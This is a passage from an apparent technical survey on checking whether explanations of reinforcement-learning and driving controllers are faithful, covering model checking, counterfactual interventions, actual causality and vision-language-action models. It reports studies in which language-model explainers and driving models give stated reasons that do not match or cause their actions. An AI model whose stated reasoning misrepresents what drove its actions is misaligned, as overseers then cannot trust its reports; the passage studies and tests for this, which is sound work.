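2. Add the states that this action can lead to, with their probabilities.
3. Repeat for each new state until no new ones appear.
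4. Pass the result to Storm.

The result is called the induced Markov chain. It has no choices left in it, because the policy has made them all, so the maximum in the earlier equations disappears:

V^π(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′).

If a hospital's policy always starts with treatment B, its patients have a 32% chance of survival. The claim "A new patient has an 86% chance" is therefore false for this hospital, although it would be true with the best available treatment. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the method to policies that choose actions at random.

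In the bridge study, the chain had 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full model. It can be used to refute specific explanations. "The policy left all three bridges alone that year to save money" is false because the policy doesn't leave all three alone in any of the 27,856 states. "Repairs stopped because the budget had run out" is almost certainly false because the probability of ever exhausting the budget is about one in a million.

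The chain can also be used to test what would happen under different actions. Suppose the explainer writes, "The policy replaced the bridge because major maintenance would have left it more likely to fail." Gross substituted major maintenance for every replacement and rebuilt the chain, and the failure probability stayed at 3.55%. Overall, replacement gave no extra protection over major maintenance under this policy. The result doesn't settle the explainer's claim about one bridge, and it might only mean that the policy rarely chose replacement.

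These are still mostly facts about behaviour and its consequences. Gross also gave the policy a coarser version of bridge 1's condition, with three levels instead of ten, and the failure probability barely changed (3.542% instead of 3.547%). So the policy doesn't need the exact rating for safety, but it may still have chosen different repairs with the coarser one. To find out whether the rating affected a particular action, the tester has to compare the actions.

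### An earlier attempt at explaining unsafe actions

Before using model checking to grade explainers, Gross and Spieker used it to find actions that needed explaining (*Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, 2024). They created a cleaning-robot environment and kept it private so that no language model could have been trained on it. Storm checked the induced chain, and their software extracted each state and action that led directly to a safety violation. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the environment and one of these cases, and asked, "What went wrong during execution?" It wrote an explanation and proposed another action. Gross and Spieker then changed the policy to use the proposed actions and ran Storm again.

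GPT-4 Turbo's alternative actions reduced the probability of running out of energy from 0.603 to 0.406. Switching to the policy's own second choice raised it to 0.660, so GPT-4 Turbo was doing more than avoiding the action that had just failed. For the other three kinds of violation, both methods reduced the probability by the same amount. A description written specifically for the energy problem lowered the probability of running out of energy to 0.265, so the result depended heavily on wording. Only actions one step before a violation could be changed, which is probably too late to prevent many cases of running out of energy.

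Storm evaluated the repairs here, but Gross and Spieker checked the explanations much less rigorously. They read 44 of them and judged about three-quarters to be sensible, a standard they acknowledge may be subjective. A model can suggest charging the battery for a bad reason and still improve the result. Their 2026 work addresses this by asking about facts that Storm can check directly, but leaves open whether the model would use those facts correctly when writing an explanation.

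### Large environments, wrong models and missing models

An exact model quickly becomes too big to check. Gross and colleagues used a laptop with 8 GB of memory to study an agent avoiding two obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had 1,077,628 states and 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. Storm could check the chain for one trained policy, which had 29.3 million transitions, but on a 12 × 12 grid that check failed too.

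The braking controller would reach this limit almost immediately. With 100 distances, 50 closing speeds, three light colours and a pedestrian who is either present or absent, it has 30,000 states. Adding one more vehicle with its own distance and speed multiplies that by 5,000, giving 150 million. A bigger computer helps, but each further vehicle multiplies the number of states by another 5,000.

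The answers are exact only for the model, which may be wrong. Gross made up some of the deterioration rates for the bridges, and the sepsis model groups patients into clusters using records from 2001 to 2012. The 2022 tool doesn't assume any formal relation between a policy's training environment and the model used to check the policy. An oracle built on a bad model will mark true statements as false, and would have done so with GPT-4o's correct remark that a warm box cools on its own.

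A model can rank two actions correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. In the hospital model, treatment A gives at least a 0.8 chance of survival and treatment B at most 0.8, however the probabilities in the admitted state are divided between the listed outcomes. Errors in those probabilities can therefore make the figure of 86% wrong, but they can't reverse the ranking. The ranking could still be wrong if the model leaves out an outcome, such as treatment A sometimes killing patients outright.

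Most explainers are used where nobody has an exact model, and Gross and Spieker suggest that their scores indicate how far to trust the same language models there. The scores support this only weakly. Qwen3.5's average ranged from 0.59 to 0.99 across seven small environments, so it is hard to predict its score in an eighth, and Gross and Spieker acknowledge that rewording an environment's description can change the scores. Poor results are more informative than good ones. On Frozen Lake, Qwen3.5 scored 0.55 for naming the best action, which corresponds to 6 of the 11 tiles where there is a choice to make. This is a good reason to doubt its unsupported claims about the best move in heavy traffic.

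A compromise is to model a small part of the environment. In the bridge study, Gross proposes this for finding faults in policies trained on larger systems, and argues that faults found in the small model may carry over to similar environments. A tester could model a single junction with one other car and question the explainer about it. An explainer that can't tell which states at the junction are dead ends shouldn't be relied on to judge danger, but an explainer that passes this test may still fail when there are ten cars.

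## Changing the environment to see whether the stated cause matters

If the car braked because of the pedestrian, it should not have braked with the kerb empty and everything else the same. A tester can check this by removing the pedestrian and running the controller again. Researchers call such a change an environment perturbation or an intervention, and they call the resulting situation a counterfactual state. The test doesn't require an exact model of the environment. Because the tester decides when a pedestrian appears, the red lights and short gaps that coincided with pedestrians in the log can't distort the result.

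### The procedure

1. Pick the cause that the explanation states.
2. Restore the situation in which the controller acted and change only that feature.
3. Run the policy again and compare its action with the original one.
4. Repeat with a feature that the explanation doesn't mention, as a control.

In the original braking case, the vehicle ahead was 20 m away, the closing speed was 8 m/s, the light was green and a pedestrian was standing at the kerb.

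| Change | Time gap | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 s | Brake |
| Pedestrian removed | 2.5 s | Brake |
| Distance raised to 40 m | 5 s | Continue |

The explanation "because of the pedestrian" passed every check on its text and scored 94% against the log, but a single query refutes it. The control shows that the policy responds to a change in the distance to the vehicle ahead, though not to the change in the pedestrian. If the explanation had been "because the vehicle ahead was close", distance would be the stated cause and the pedestrian would be the control.

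The control is also useful because some neural networks change their action after almost any change to the input. If changing an uncited feature alters the action as often as changing the cited one, the explanation hasn't identified a feature with any special influence on the action.

The size of the change matters too. At 22 m the gap is 2.75 s and the car still brakes, so a tester who tried no other distance would wrongly conclude that distance was irrelevant. It is better to try several values. If the explanation gives a threshold, values just above and below it make a sharper test. At 23 m the gap is about 2.9 s and the car should brake, and at 25 m it is about 3.1 s and the car should continue.

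The tester also has to choose when to make the change, based on what the explanation claims. Editing the pedestrian entry just before the decision tests whether the policy responds to that entry, while deleting the pedestrian from a simulation five seconds earlier tests whether the history of the scene affected the decision.

### Necessity, sufficiency and probability

A feature is necessary for an action if changing only that feature changes the action. It is sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the action the same, whatever values the other features take. In the original case, the short gap is both necessary and sufficient for braking. The action changes when the gap rises to 5 s, and the car brakes under all six combinations of light colour and pedestrian when the gap is held at 2.5 s.

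Sufficiency is often a matter of degree, and the score should then be compared with how often the controller takes the same action without the stated cause. Suppose the tester keeps the pedestrian and tries distances of 20, 40 and 60 m, closing speeds of 4 and 8 m/s, and three light colours. The car brakes in 8 of these 18 states, or 44%, but it brakes in the same 8 combinations without the pedestrian, so the 44% is not evidence that the pedestrian influences braking.

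For a random policy, one rerun proves little, so the tester compares probabilities instead:

Δ = P(a | do(X = x)) − P(a | do(X = x′)),

where a is the original action, x is the feature's original value and x′ is the changed one. The notation "do" means that the tester sets the feature, rather than selecting logged states in which it happened to have that value. For the pedestrian, Δ is zero. If another car brakes with probability 0.9 when a pedestrian is present and 0.6 when the kerb is empty, Δ is 0.3. "Because of the pedestrian" is then partly right, although the car would often have braked anyway.

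### Claims read off heat maps

Researchers were testing explanations this way before language models wrote them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined claims based on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers on reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct evidence, and only two of those three involved changing what the agent saw. Some claims were untestable. One said that a game-playing agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove this false.

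Atrey and colleagues recommend that claims specify which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and how it behaves as a result. They tested three of their own claims in this form using Toybox, a version of some Atari games in which an experimenter can set every object's position.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular explanation was that the agent learns to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and the heat map highlighted the tunnel. When the researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the highlighting became weaker on one side and stronger on the other, so it evidently depended on location as well as the tunnel.

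In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the heat map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the score, randomized it, reset it every few steps, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four interventions reduced the agent's reward somewhat, but the highlighting of the score barely changed. Changes in reward and highlighting were only weakly correlated (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27).

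The third claim was that the agent paid more attention to nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how strongly the heat map highlighted them.

These experiments are good evidence against reading explanations off heat maps, but weaker evidence about the agents. In the tests with bricks and enemies, the researchers measured changes in the heat map, not in the agent's behaviour, so the Breakout agent might still aim at tunnels. They measured behaviour only in the score experiment. Its result supports the claim that the score mattered, though a score that counts down from 3,000 might disrupt an agent's play simply because it is unfamiliar.

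### Letting the explainer run experiments

A language model can also request interventions before it writes. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built a system called AXIS that connects the explainer to a driving simulator. The explainer receives a description of the road, the vehicles' movements and the user's question, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" It can then use four commands:

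- ADD puts in a new vehicle with a given start and destination.
- REMOVE deletes a vehicle from the start of the simulation.
- WHATIF makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time.
- WHAT asks what a vehicle was doing at a particular time.

After each command, the simulator plays out the altered scene and software turns the result into text. The explainer then writes an interim explanation and issues another command, for up to ten rounds. At the end, it writes a final explanation based on everything it has received. Most models stopped on their own, after about five rounds on average.

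Gyevnár and colleagues tested five models on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios involved normal driving, two included a vehicle behaving irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. Claude 3.5 graded the explanations from 1 to 5 by comparing them with an expert's. It also predicted the car's goal and next action from four options, with and without the explanations. The table compares explanations from AXIS with those written without the simulator.

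| Explainer | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| No explanation | – | 56% | 53% |

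Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction improved for four. Next-action prediction improved for two models and got worse for three. The paper's headline gain of 23% in goal prediction is relative. For GPT-4.1, it corresponds to 14 percentage points. All the models' accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 22, so this gain is only three more correct answers.

The gains in correctness are probably too high as well. For each question, the researchers reported the AXIS explanation from the round with the best combination of correctness and preference scores from Claude, but they didn't select the explanations written without the simulator this way. Picking the best of about five attempts by the score being reported would raise that score even if the simulator were useless. The researchers also plotted the results round by round without this selection and report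 that these too could beat the baseline, which is better evidence.

Some explainers handled the evidence badly. In later rounds, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries and then based its explanation only on that last result. DeepSeek-V3 used REMOVE and WHATIF less, and had the lowest correctness score with AXIS.

### Why simulation results in the prompt are not a test

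Simulator results give the explainer better information, but its text may still disagree with them. AXIS doesn't check the finished sentences against the simulator. The explainer also chooses the experiments, so it may never run one that could contradict the explanation it gives.

In the lane-changing scenario, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that vehicle 0 had moved "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. It cited two simulations, one in which vehicle 1's manoeuvre was prevented and vehicle 0 stayed in its lane, and one in which vehicle 1 was removed and vehicle 0 had nothing to avoid. This is decent evidence that vehicle 1 was necessary for the move. But "exclusively" implies that no other vehicle mattered, and neither simulation tests that. A tester could remove vehicle 2 and see whether vehicle 0 still changes lanes.

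In a test after the fact, someone other than the explainer chooses interventions to check the finished claim. The tester can use the same simulator as the explainer if the scenes are ones the explainer hasn't seen. Repeating one of the explainer's own queries shows only whether the explainer copied the result correctly.

### How counterfactuals are produced

AXIS mostly alters other vehicles. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, alter the controller's own behaviour instead. Their controller sets the voltages of two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and has to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. A user can ask for three kinds of alternative:

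- a fixed action, such as holding pump 1 at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds;
- a different style of control, such as "more conservative";
- a different policy altogether, such as a simple on-off controller, for which a language model writes the code.

For a change of style, the software adjusts the voltages from the original run. If aₜ is the original voltage at time t and bₜ the altered one, then

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − bₜ₋₁).

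With α = 0.3, a pump at 2 volts moves only to 2.6 volts when the original voltage jumps to 4. Values of α above 1 exaggerate changes. The simulator then shows how the water levels would have changed, and a language model explains the comparison.

Such a simulation can test claims about consequences. At one point, the water level in a lower tank briefly moved away from its target before moving towards it. Simulating the opposite action prevented this, but made the same problem worse in the other lower tank and reduced overall performance. So a claim that the controller's choice avoided worse problems elsewhere would be right about the consequences. But this wouldn't show that the controller chose the voltages for that reason, because nobody had changed what the controller observed.

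GPT-4.1 matched about 97% of the 90 test questions to the right kind of analysis and always extracted the right settings. These scores show that the system can interpret requests, but they don't measure whether its explanations are faithful. Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations only by discussing examples.

Another approach is to choose an action and search for a state that would produce it. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator network to make small edits to the images that a driving or game-playing policy receives, so that the policy chooses an alternative action picked by the user. A second network helps keep the edited images realistic, and a saliency map steers the edits towards regions that affect the policy. In one highway scene where the policy had kept its lane, the generator added a vehicle ahead to make the policy move right.

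The researchers use three main measures. Validity is the share of edits that produce the requested action, sparsity is the share of pixels that changed, and proximity is the average size of the changes. Validity was 99% to 100% for all three policies tested on the highway, but only 39% to 43% in the game Ms. Pac-Man.

An edited image can have high validity without making sense. An older method reached 100% validity in two games by repeatedly generating nearly the same scene, and in Pong it drew a second paddle and changed the score. Another method moved vehicles off the road. SAFE-RL's images look better, but its edits to highway scenes still changed 49% to 58% of the pixels. A person might describe the edit as "a vehicle appeared ahead" when the policy was responding to fainter changes elsewhere. To check, a tester could put a vehicle in the same place in the simulator, let the simulator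 draw the image, and see whether the action still changes.

The search also doesn't test a stated cause directly. Several edits might change the action, and the generator returns whichever one it finds. SAFE-RL favours edits in salient regions, although Atrey and colleagues found saliency an unreliable guide to what matters. The search is therefore more useful for suggesting causes than for confirming them.

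### Small changes to the actions

Testers can also disturb actions at random and observe what follows. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Kekić, Schneider and colleagues add a small random shift to every action before it takes effect. They record the states, actions and total reward Y of each run. Software then looks for one number Z, calculated from the states and actions, that changes with the shifts and accounts for the changes in Y. The functions used to calculate Z are simple enough to plot, so a person can see which variables mattered and when.

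The task in one experiment was to swing a pendulum upright. The task is symmetrical, but a comparison of average rewards confirmed that one policy earned more when it swung clockwise. Another policy let the pendulum tip over from the top and then swung it through a full circle to recover. The method correctly identified that pushing harder the other way near the top would have helped.

The researchers also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. Its reward was high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when the arm swung forward too early. Balls near the outer edge of the table or the net were harder to return, which was consistent with the positions of 400 balls that the robot had missed.

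The study involved no language model, but its findings could be used to grade a model's explanations. "The robot missed because it swung too early" is a claim about why an attempt failed, and shifting the timing of the swing would test it. The researchers changed the actions but not the observations, so the method can't show why the policy swung early, and the findings about difficult balls come from natural variation in the shots rather than an intervention. Kekić and colleagues prove that Z is essentially unique if an exact solution exists, but only for a restricted class of systems. They also note that policies with image inputs would need extra processing.

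### Changing what the explainer sees

The same intervention can test the explainer. The tester changes a feature, reruns the policy, gives the new situation to the explainer, and compares the new action and explanation with the originals.

| | The stated reason changes | The stated reason stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The action changes** | Expected if the feature was a cause, but the new reason still needs checking | The explainer has missed something that affects the policy |
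| **The action stays the same** | The explainer may be relying on something the policy ignores | Expected if the feature was irrelevant |

Removing the pedestrian from the braking case would probably give the result in the lower left cell. The car would still brake, but the explainer would now write that the vehicle ahead was close. This second explanation would be right, and the test would show that the first was wrong.

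The top row is less informative, because an explanation of a different action will nearly always give a different reason. The tester should compare reasons, not wording, and run the explainer several times on the unchanged situation to see how much its answers vary. A result of "the same" can also be a bad sign, as when the explanation still cites the pedestrian after the tester has removed the pedestrian.

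An experiment can also alter only the explainer's input and leave the policy alone, as Suntharamoorthy and colleagues did with a disguised Lunar Lander. The recorded flights were the same, so the correct explanations were too. Yet correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 and Llama had been relying on prior knowledge of the game, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the recorded flight. GPT-5 and Llama's explanations scored the same or better on every other measure, including helpfulness, so a reader might not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

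The evidence for this is fairly weak. GPT-5 graded its own explanations along with others, and language models may favour their own output. One of the researchers read all the graded explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, but nobody else repeated the check. The disguise was also mild, so a model might still recognize a craft with engines and two landing legs. The researchers acknowledge this and call for more radical changes.

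Even with a perfect disguise, worse performance without the game's name would not show whether the model had been reciting facts about typical failures or using its knowledge of the game to interpret the numbers correctly. A stronger test would keep the name but change the physics, for example by making the left engine push the craft the other way. The model would then explain the flight correctly if it relied on the recorded data, but not if it relied on remembered facts.

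### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose the gap is 2.5 s and the light is red. Changing one feature at a time now suggests that nothing caused the braking.

| Change | Action |
|---|---|
| Gap raised to 5 s | Brake |
| Light changed to green | Brake |
| Both | Continue |

This is overdetermination, in which two causes are present and either alone would have produced the action. A tester who required the stated cause to be necessary would reject the explanation "because the light was red", although the red light alone would have been enough to make this policy brake.

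The same problem arises in law with the but-for test, which asks whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so neither passes the test. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of a particular event, addresses this by allowing the tester to check one cause with the other removed. When the light is set to green, the gap determines whether the controller brakes or continues, so the short gap counts as a cause. The red light also counts, because the light determines the action when the gap is set to 5 s. The pedestrian does not count, because it makes no difference under any setting of the other features.

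*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revises the theory so that the red light and the short gap together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under either version, "because the light was red" is true but incomplete. The definition also requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* points out that without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire. In the braking case, the condition excludes "the red light, the short gap and the pedestrian" as a cause.

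A score called responsibility can record the difference. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives it as

ρ = 1/(|X| + |Z|),

where |X| is the number of features in the cause and |Z| is the number of other features that the tester has to hold fixed. The red light and the short gap together make up a cause of two features with nothing held fixed, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. It is different when both features are needed. With a green light, the car brakes at 20 m and 8 m/s, but not at 40 m and 8 m/s or at 20 m and 4 m/s. Distance and closing speed each pass the but-for test alone, so each has a responsibility of 1.

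In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it before Billy's arrives. Most people would call only Suzy's throw the cause, but a causal model that includes just the two throws and the broken bottle doesn't distinguish between the throws. It needs extra variables for whose rock hit. A braking program that checks the light first, and skips checking the gap if the light is red, has the same structure. The tester must be able to see which checks ran to say that the light alone caused the braking.

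The number of possible joint causes grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, but over a million combinations in all. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, reduce the search for controllers of a Mountain Car, a Lunar Lander and a simulated F-16 fighter jet. They have a logic solver search a simplified model for a run in which the cause and the failure both occur, and another in which neither does. They then use a second simplified model to check that the failure always follows the cause in similar runs. If a check fails, the software adds detail to the model and tries again. This was several orders of magnitude faster than searching the full model. It can miss causes, but the ones it reports meet the definition. Their aim was to find the earliest bad decision that led to a safety failure,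 not to explain why the controller made it.

For everyday testing, a rule that takes less work is usually enough. If removing the stated cause doesn't change the action, the tester should look for other features that might be sufficient to produce it, neutralize them, and remove the stated cause again.

### Features that cannot change alone

The time gap depends on the distance and the closing speed, so if the action changes when the distance rises to 40 m, the policy might be responding to the gap or to the distance itself. The tester can raise the gap to 5 s either by doubling the distance or by halving the closing speed. If the car continues in both cases, the gap is the better explanation. If it continues only when the distance changes, the policy probably uses distance.

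The tank controller is harder to test because its inputs include both the water level in each lower tank and the error, which is the difference between that level and its target. Changing the level while the target stays fixed also changes the error, so the tester has to move the target by the same amount to change the level alone.

Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that accidentally changes other relevant things, such as moving a player to a new position and thereby changing its distance from every enemy. This is hard to avoid in traffic because drivers react to one another, so if the tester deletes one vehicle, the others may speed up. The tester can address this by running the edited scene twice, once with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements and once with them free to react. If the action changes only in the second run, the deleted vehicle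 affected the controller through the others.

### Unfamiliar states and policies with memory

An intervention can produce an off-distribution state, one unlike anything in the policy's training. The policy may then act strangely, and the change in its action is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Blurring part of an image often has this effect, because no real scene contains a blurred patch. It is better to change the objects in the simulator and have it render the image.

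It also helps to choose values from the policy's own log. In Amidar, a tester could replace the displayed score with one the agent reached at another point in the game, instead of counting down from 3,000. Several realistic replacements are better than one extreme value. If an equally unusual change to an irrelevant feature has the same effect, the policy is probably reacting to the unfamiliar input. Small changes are less likely to be unfamiliar but may fail to cross a threshold, as at 22 m in the braking case.

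Many policies also use past observations. Suppose a car's policy uses images from the last two seconds. Removing a pedestrian from only the latest image would leave the action unchanged, and the tester would wrongly conclude that pedestrians don't matter. The change has to cover all the observations that the policy uses.

The altered history must also be consistent. The policies that Samadi and colleagues studied received four images at a time, and an added vehicle had to move plausibly from one image to the next. An earlier method edited one image and repeated it four times, which makes every vehicle look stationary relative to the camera. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions don't work well on policies with a longer internal memory, because earlier interventions may affect later results. A tester who can save the controller's internal state can restore it before each rerun.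 Otherwise, each rerun has to start from the beginning of the scene.

### How many reruns, and how good a simulator

For a random policy, the uncertainty in Δ depends on the number of reruns. If the car brakes in a share p of n reruns with the pedestrian and a share q of n reruns without, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n].

If the controller brakes 90% of the time in one version and 80% in the other, 100 reruns of each give a difference of 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The tester needs about 200 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Larger differences require far fewer reruns. A tester who can read the policy's action probabilities directly doesn't need to estimate them from reruns.

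Giving both versions the same random events, such as the same sensor noise, often reduces the number of reruns needed, because those events no longer add to the difference between the versions. Testing many features increases the number needed. With 20 irrelevant features and a 5% significance level, one will appear to matter on average, so the tester needs a stricter level or a fresh set of reruns to confirm the result.

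The results also depend on the simulator. In AXIS, the simulated vehicles follow planning algorithms, and real drivers might respond differently when another vehicle disappears. A sensible first step is to replay the original scene unchanged. If the simulated controller doesn't repeat the action it took on the road, its response to a changed scene isn't evidence about the original decision.

Passing that step shows only that the simulator gets one scene right. The tester can also vary the settings that nobody knows exactly, such as other drivers' reaction times, to see whether the result holds, and repeat a few of the most important cases on a closed track. Most of this is unnecessary for claims about what the policy responds to at a single moment, because the tester can edit the observation and query the real controller without simulating traffic.

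## Controllers that write their reasoning before they act

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and instructions as input and outputs actions. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text could have influenced the action. A tester can find out whether it did by changing the text and checking whether the action changes.

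### From images to text to trajectory

Let x be everything a driving model receives: the camera images, the car's recent speed and positions, and any navigation instruction. The model first writes reasoning c and then produces a trajectory a, which is a list of points the car should reach over the next few seconds. In symbols,

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x),

where "~" means that the model draws its output from those probabilities. The second expression contains x as well as c, so the images and the recent motion can also affect the trajectory directly. Suppose the braking car had a model like this, and it wrote "There is a pedestrian at the kerb, so brake." The same images show the vehicle 20 m ahead, and the trajectory might depend only on that.

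These designs connect the text to the trajectory in different ways, but none guarantees that what the text says affects the trajectory. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with codes for short movements. The two Alpamayo models, R1 and 1.5, write one sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." A separate network then refines random noise into a trajectory, using the images and the model's internal record of the sentence. ORION answers three questions, about the scene, the important objects and the right action, and passes a compressed version of all this to its planner.

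### Why reasoning can help without governing the action

Learning to write about a scene may teach a network to represent pedestrians, traffic lights and lanes more accurately, and the network can use those representations to act even if it ignores the words. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on robot arms in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. Some of their policies learned to write reasoning during training but wrote none when they controlled the robot. One of these learned to act with or without reasoning because the researchers left it out of some training examples. This policy succeeded on about 90% of the tasks in a standard simulated benchmark, roughly the same as a policy that wrote its reasoning every time. Adding meaningless text, which only gave the model more computation, did not help.

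On real robots, the policy that wrote its reasoning still performed best, although the policies that skipped this step were about three times as fast. So the text, or the computation used to write it, probably improved performance there.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found a more extreme case in driving. They trained versions of the same model on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving, leaving out different information for each version. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training data after seeing the route the human driver took, so the models learned from post hoc explanations.

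| What the model used | Planning score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Images, vehicle data and reasoning | 92.6 |
| Images and vehicle data | 92.6 |
| Vehicle data only | 92.9 |
| Images and reasoning | 54.6 |

The vehicle data consisted of the car's speed, recent positions and navigation goal. A model with no images and no reasoning did as well as the full version, evidently by continuing the car's recent motion. The score probably exaggerates how well continuing the recent motion works, because it covers only the next three seconds and the car's errors can't build up. When the simulated car followed its own plans, the version without vehicle data scored 79.2.

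Song and colleagues also mirrored the sideways part of the recorded motion, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every sample they inspected, the model then planned to go the wrong way while its reasoning still described the correct manoeuvre. Reinforcement learning did not solve the problem, but it rewarded only accurate positions and speeds and correct formatting, not agreement between the plan and the reasoning.

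### Three separate questions

Studies of these models ask different things, often under the name of faithfulness:

- Does the text match the scene? The tester compares the words with what is on the road.
- Does the action match the text? The tester compares the words with the trajectory.
- Does the text cause the action? The tester changes the words and looks for a change in the trajectory.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. If the car writes "There is a pedestrian at the kerb, so brake" but brakes because of the short gap, the text matches the scene and the action but didn't cause the braking. If there is no pedestrian, but the car writes the same sentence and brakes because of it, the text is wrong about the scene but did cause the braking.

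### Comparing the text with the scene

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded driving clips. Software searched the reasoning for keywords and compared the objects it named with the labels in the dataset. The score for objects was

|E ∩ S| / |E ∪ R|,

where E is the set of objects named in the text, S the set present in the scene, and R the set the researchers counted as relevant. The average was 35.3%.

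The low score partly reflects a heavy penalty for short explanations. If a scene contains a vehicle ahead, a pedestrian and a car in the next lane, a sentence that correctly names only the vehicle ahead scores one-third. Alpamayo writes a single sentence, so it will often leave out relevant objects. When it mentioned a vehicle ahead, there was one 98.1% of the time.

The study also reports 94 missed pedestrians. Its abstract describes these as a third of the pedestrian-relevant scenes, but 94 is a third of all 282 outputs that had obstacle labels. The study counted a pedestrian as relevant if they were within 30 m in front of or behind the car and within 15 m to either side, which would include someone on the pavement behind it. Some of the omissions may be dangerous, but the figure doesn't separate those from the harmless ones.

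Judging whether the text names the objects that matter is harder. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) divides the objects in real street scenes into three groups. Active objects are affecting the car's motion, dormant ones could begin to affect it within half a second, and distractors are visible but irrelevant. At a green light, for example, the light is active, a pedestrian beside the crossing is dormant, and a parked car may be a distractor. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, and people reviewed them all and made corrections in 46% of the scenes.

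The researchers then asked 13 models 7,285 questions about these relationships. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing and 36.9% for Alpamayo-1.5. Answers that the software couldn't read counted as wrong, so scores below chance may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. The questions also concern the recorded car, so a model could answer them all correctly and still be wrong about the causes of its own trajectory.

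Across the 13 models, question-answering accuracy was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues take this as evidence that language and action are decoupled. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. Even a perfect correlation would show only that models good at one task are good at the other.

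### Comparing the action with the text

To compare words with movements, a tester has to decide what counts as a match. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) sorted both the reasoning and the planned speed into "accelerate", "maintain" and "decelerate". An ambiguous phrase or speed could belong to two categories, and they counted a match if the text and the action shared a category. They tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene had one critical feature, such as a pedestrian or a stopped car.

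ORION's actions matched its text 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo-R1's matched only 40% of the time close to a crossing pedestrian, and Alpamayo-1.5's only 13% at 10 to 20 m from a car blocking its lane. Much of the mismatch doesn't suggest that the text was unfaithful, because the Alpamayo models slowed down early and were already moving slowly while their text still called for braking.

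A good match didn't mean the text was true. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, 50% to 72% of ORION's texts described something that wasn't there. Near red lights, ORION named the right colour only 54% of the time. In a manual check of 126 of its texts, 14.3% contradicted themselves.

Mayumu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-R1 planned to keep moving in 37.9% of the cases where it had written that it would stop. They counted a stop only if the planned speed fell below 0.5 m/s by the end of the trajectory, so a car still braking for a distant light would not count as stopping. They also report low consistency in 160 of the 300 outputs (53.3%) but only 78 mismatches, so at least 82 of the low scores must have another cause, perhaps sentences in which the keyword search found no action it could check.

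In a cleaner test, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) selected scenes where the text committed to left or right and checked which side the trajectory ended on. Their paper, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used two datasets of recorded driving, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and data | Ended on the stated side | Gap between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
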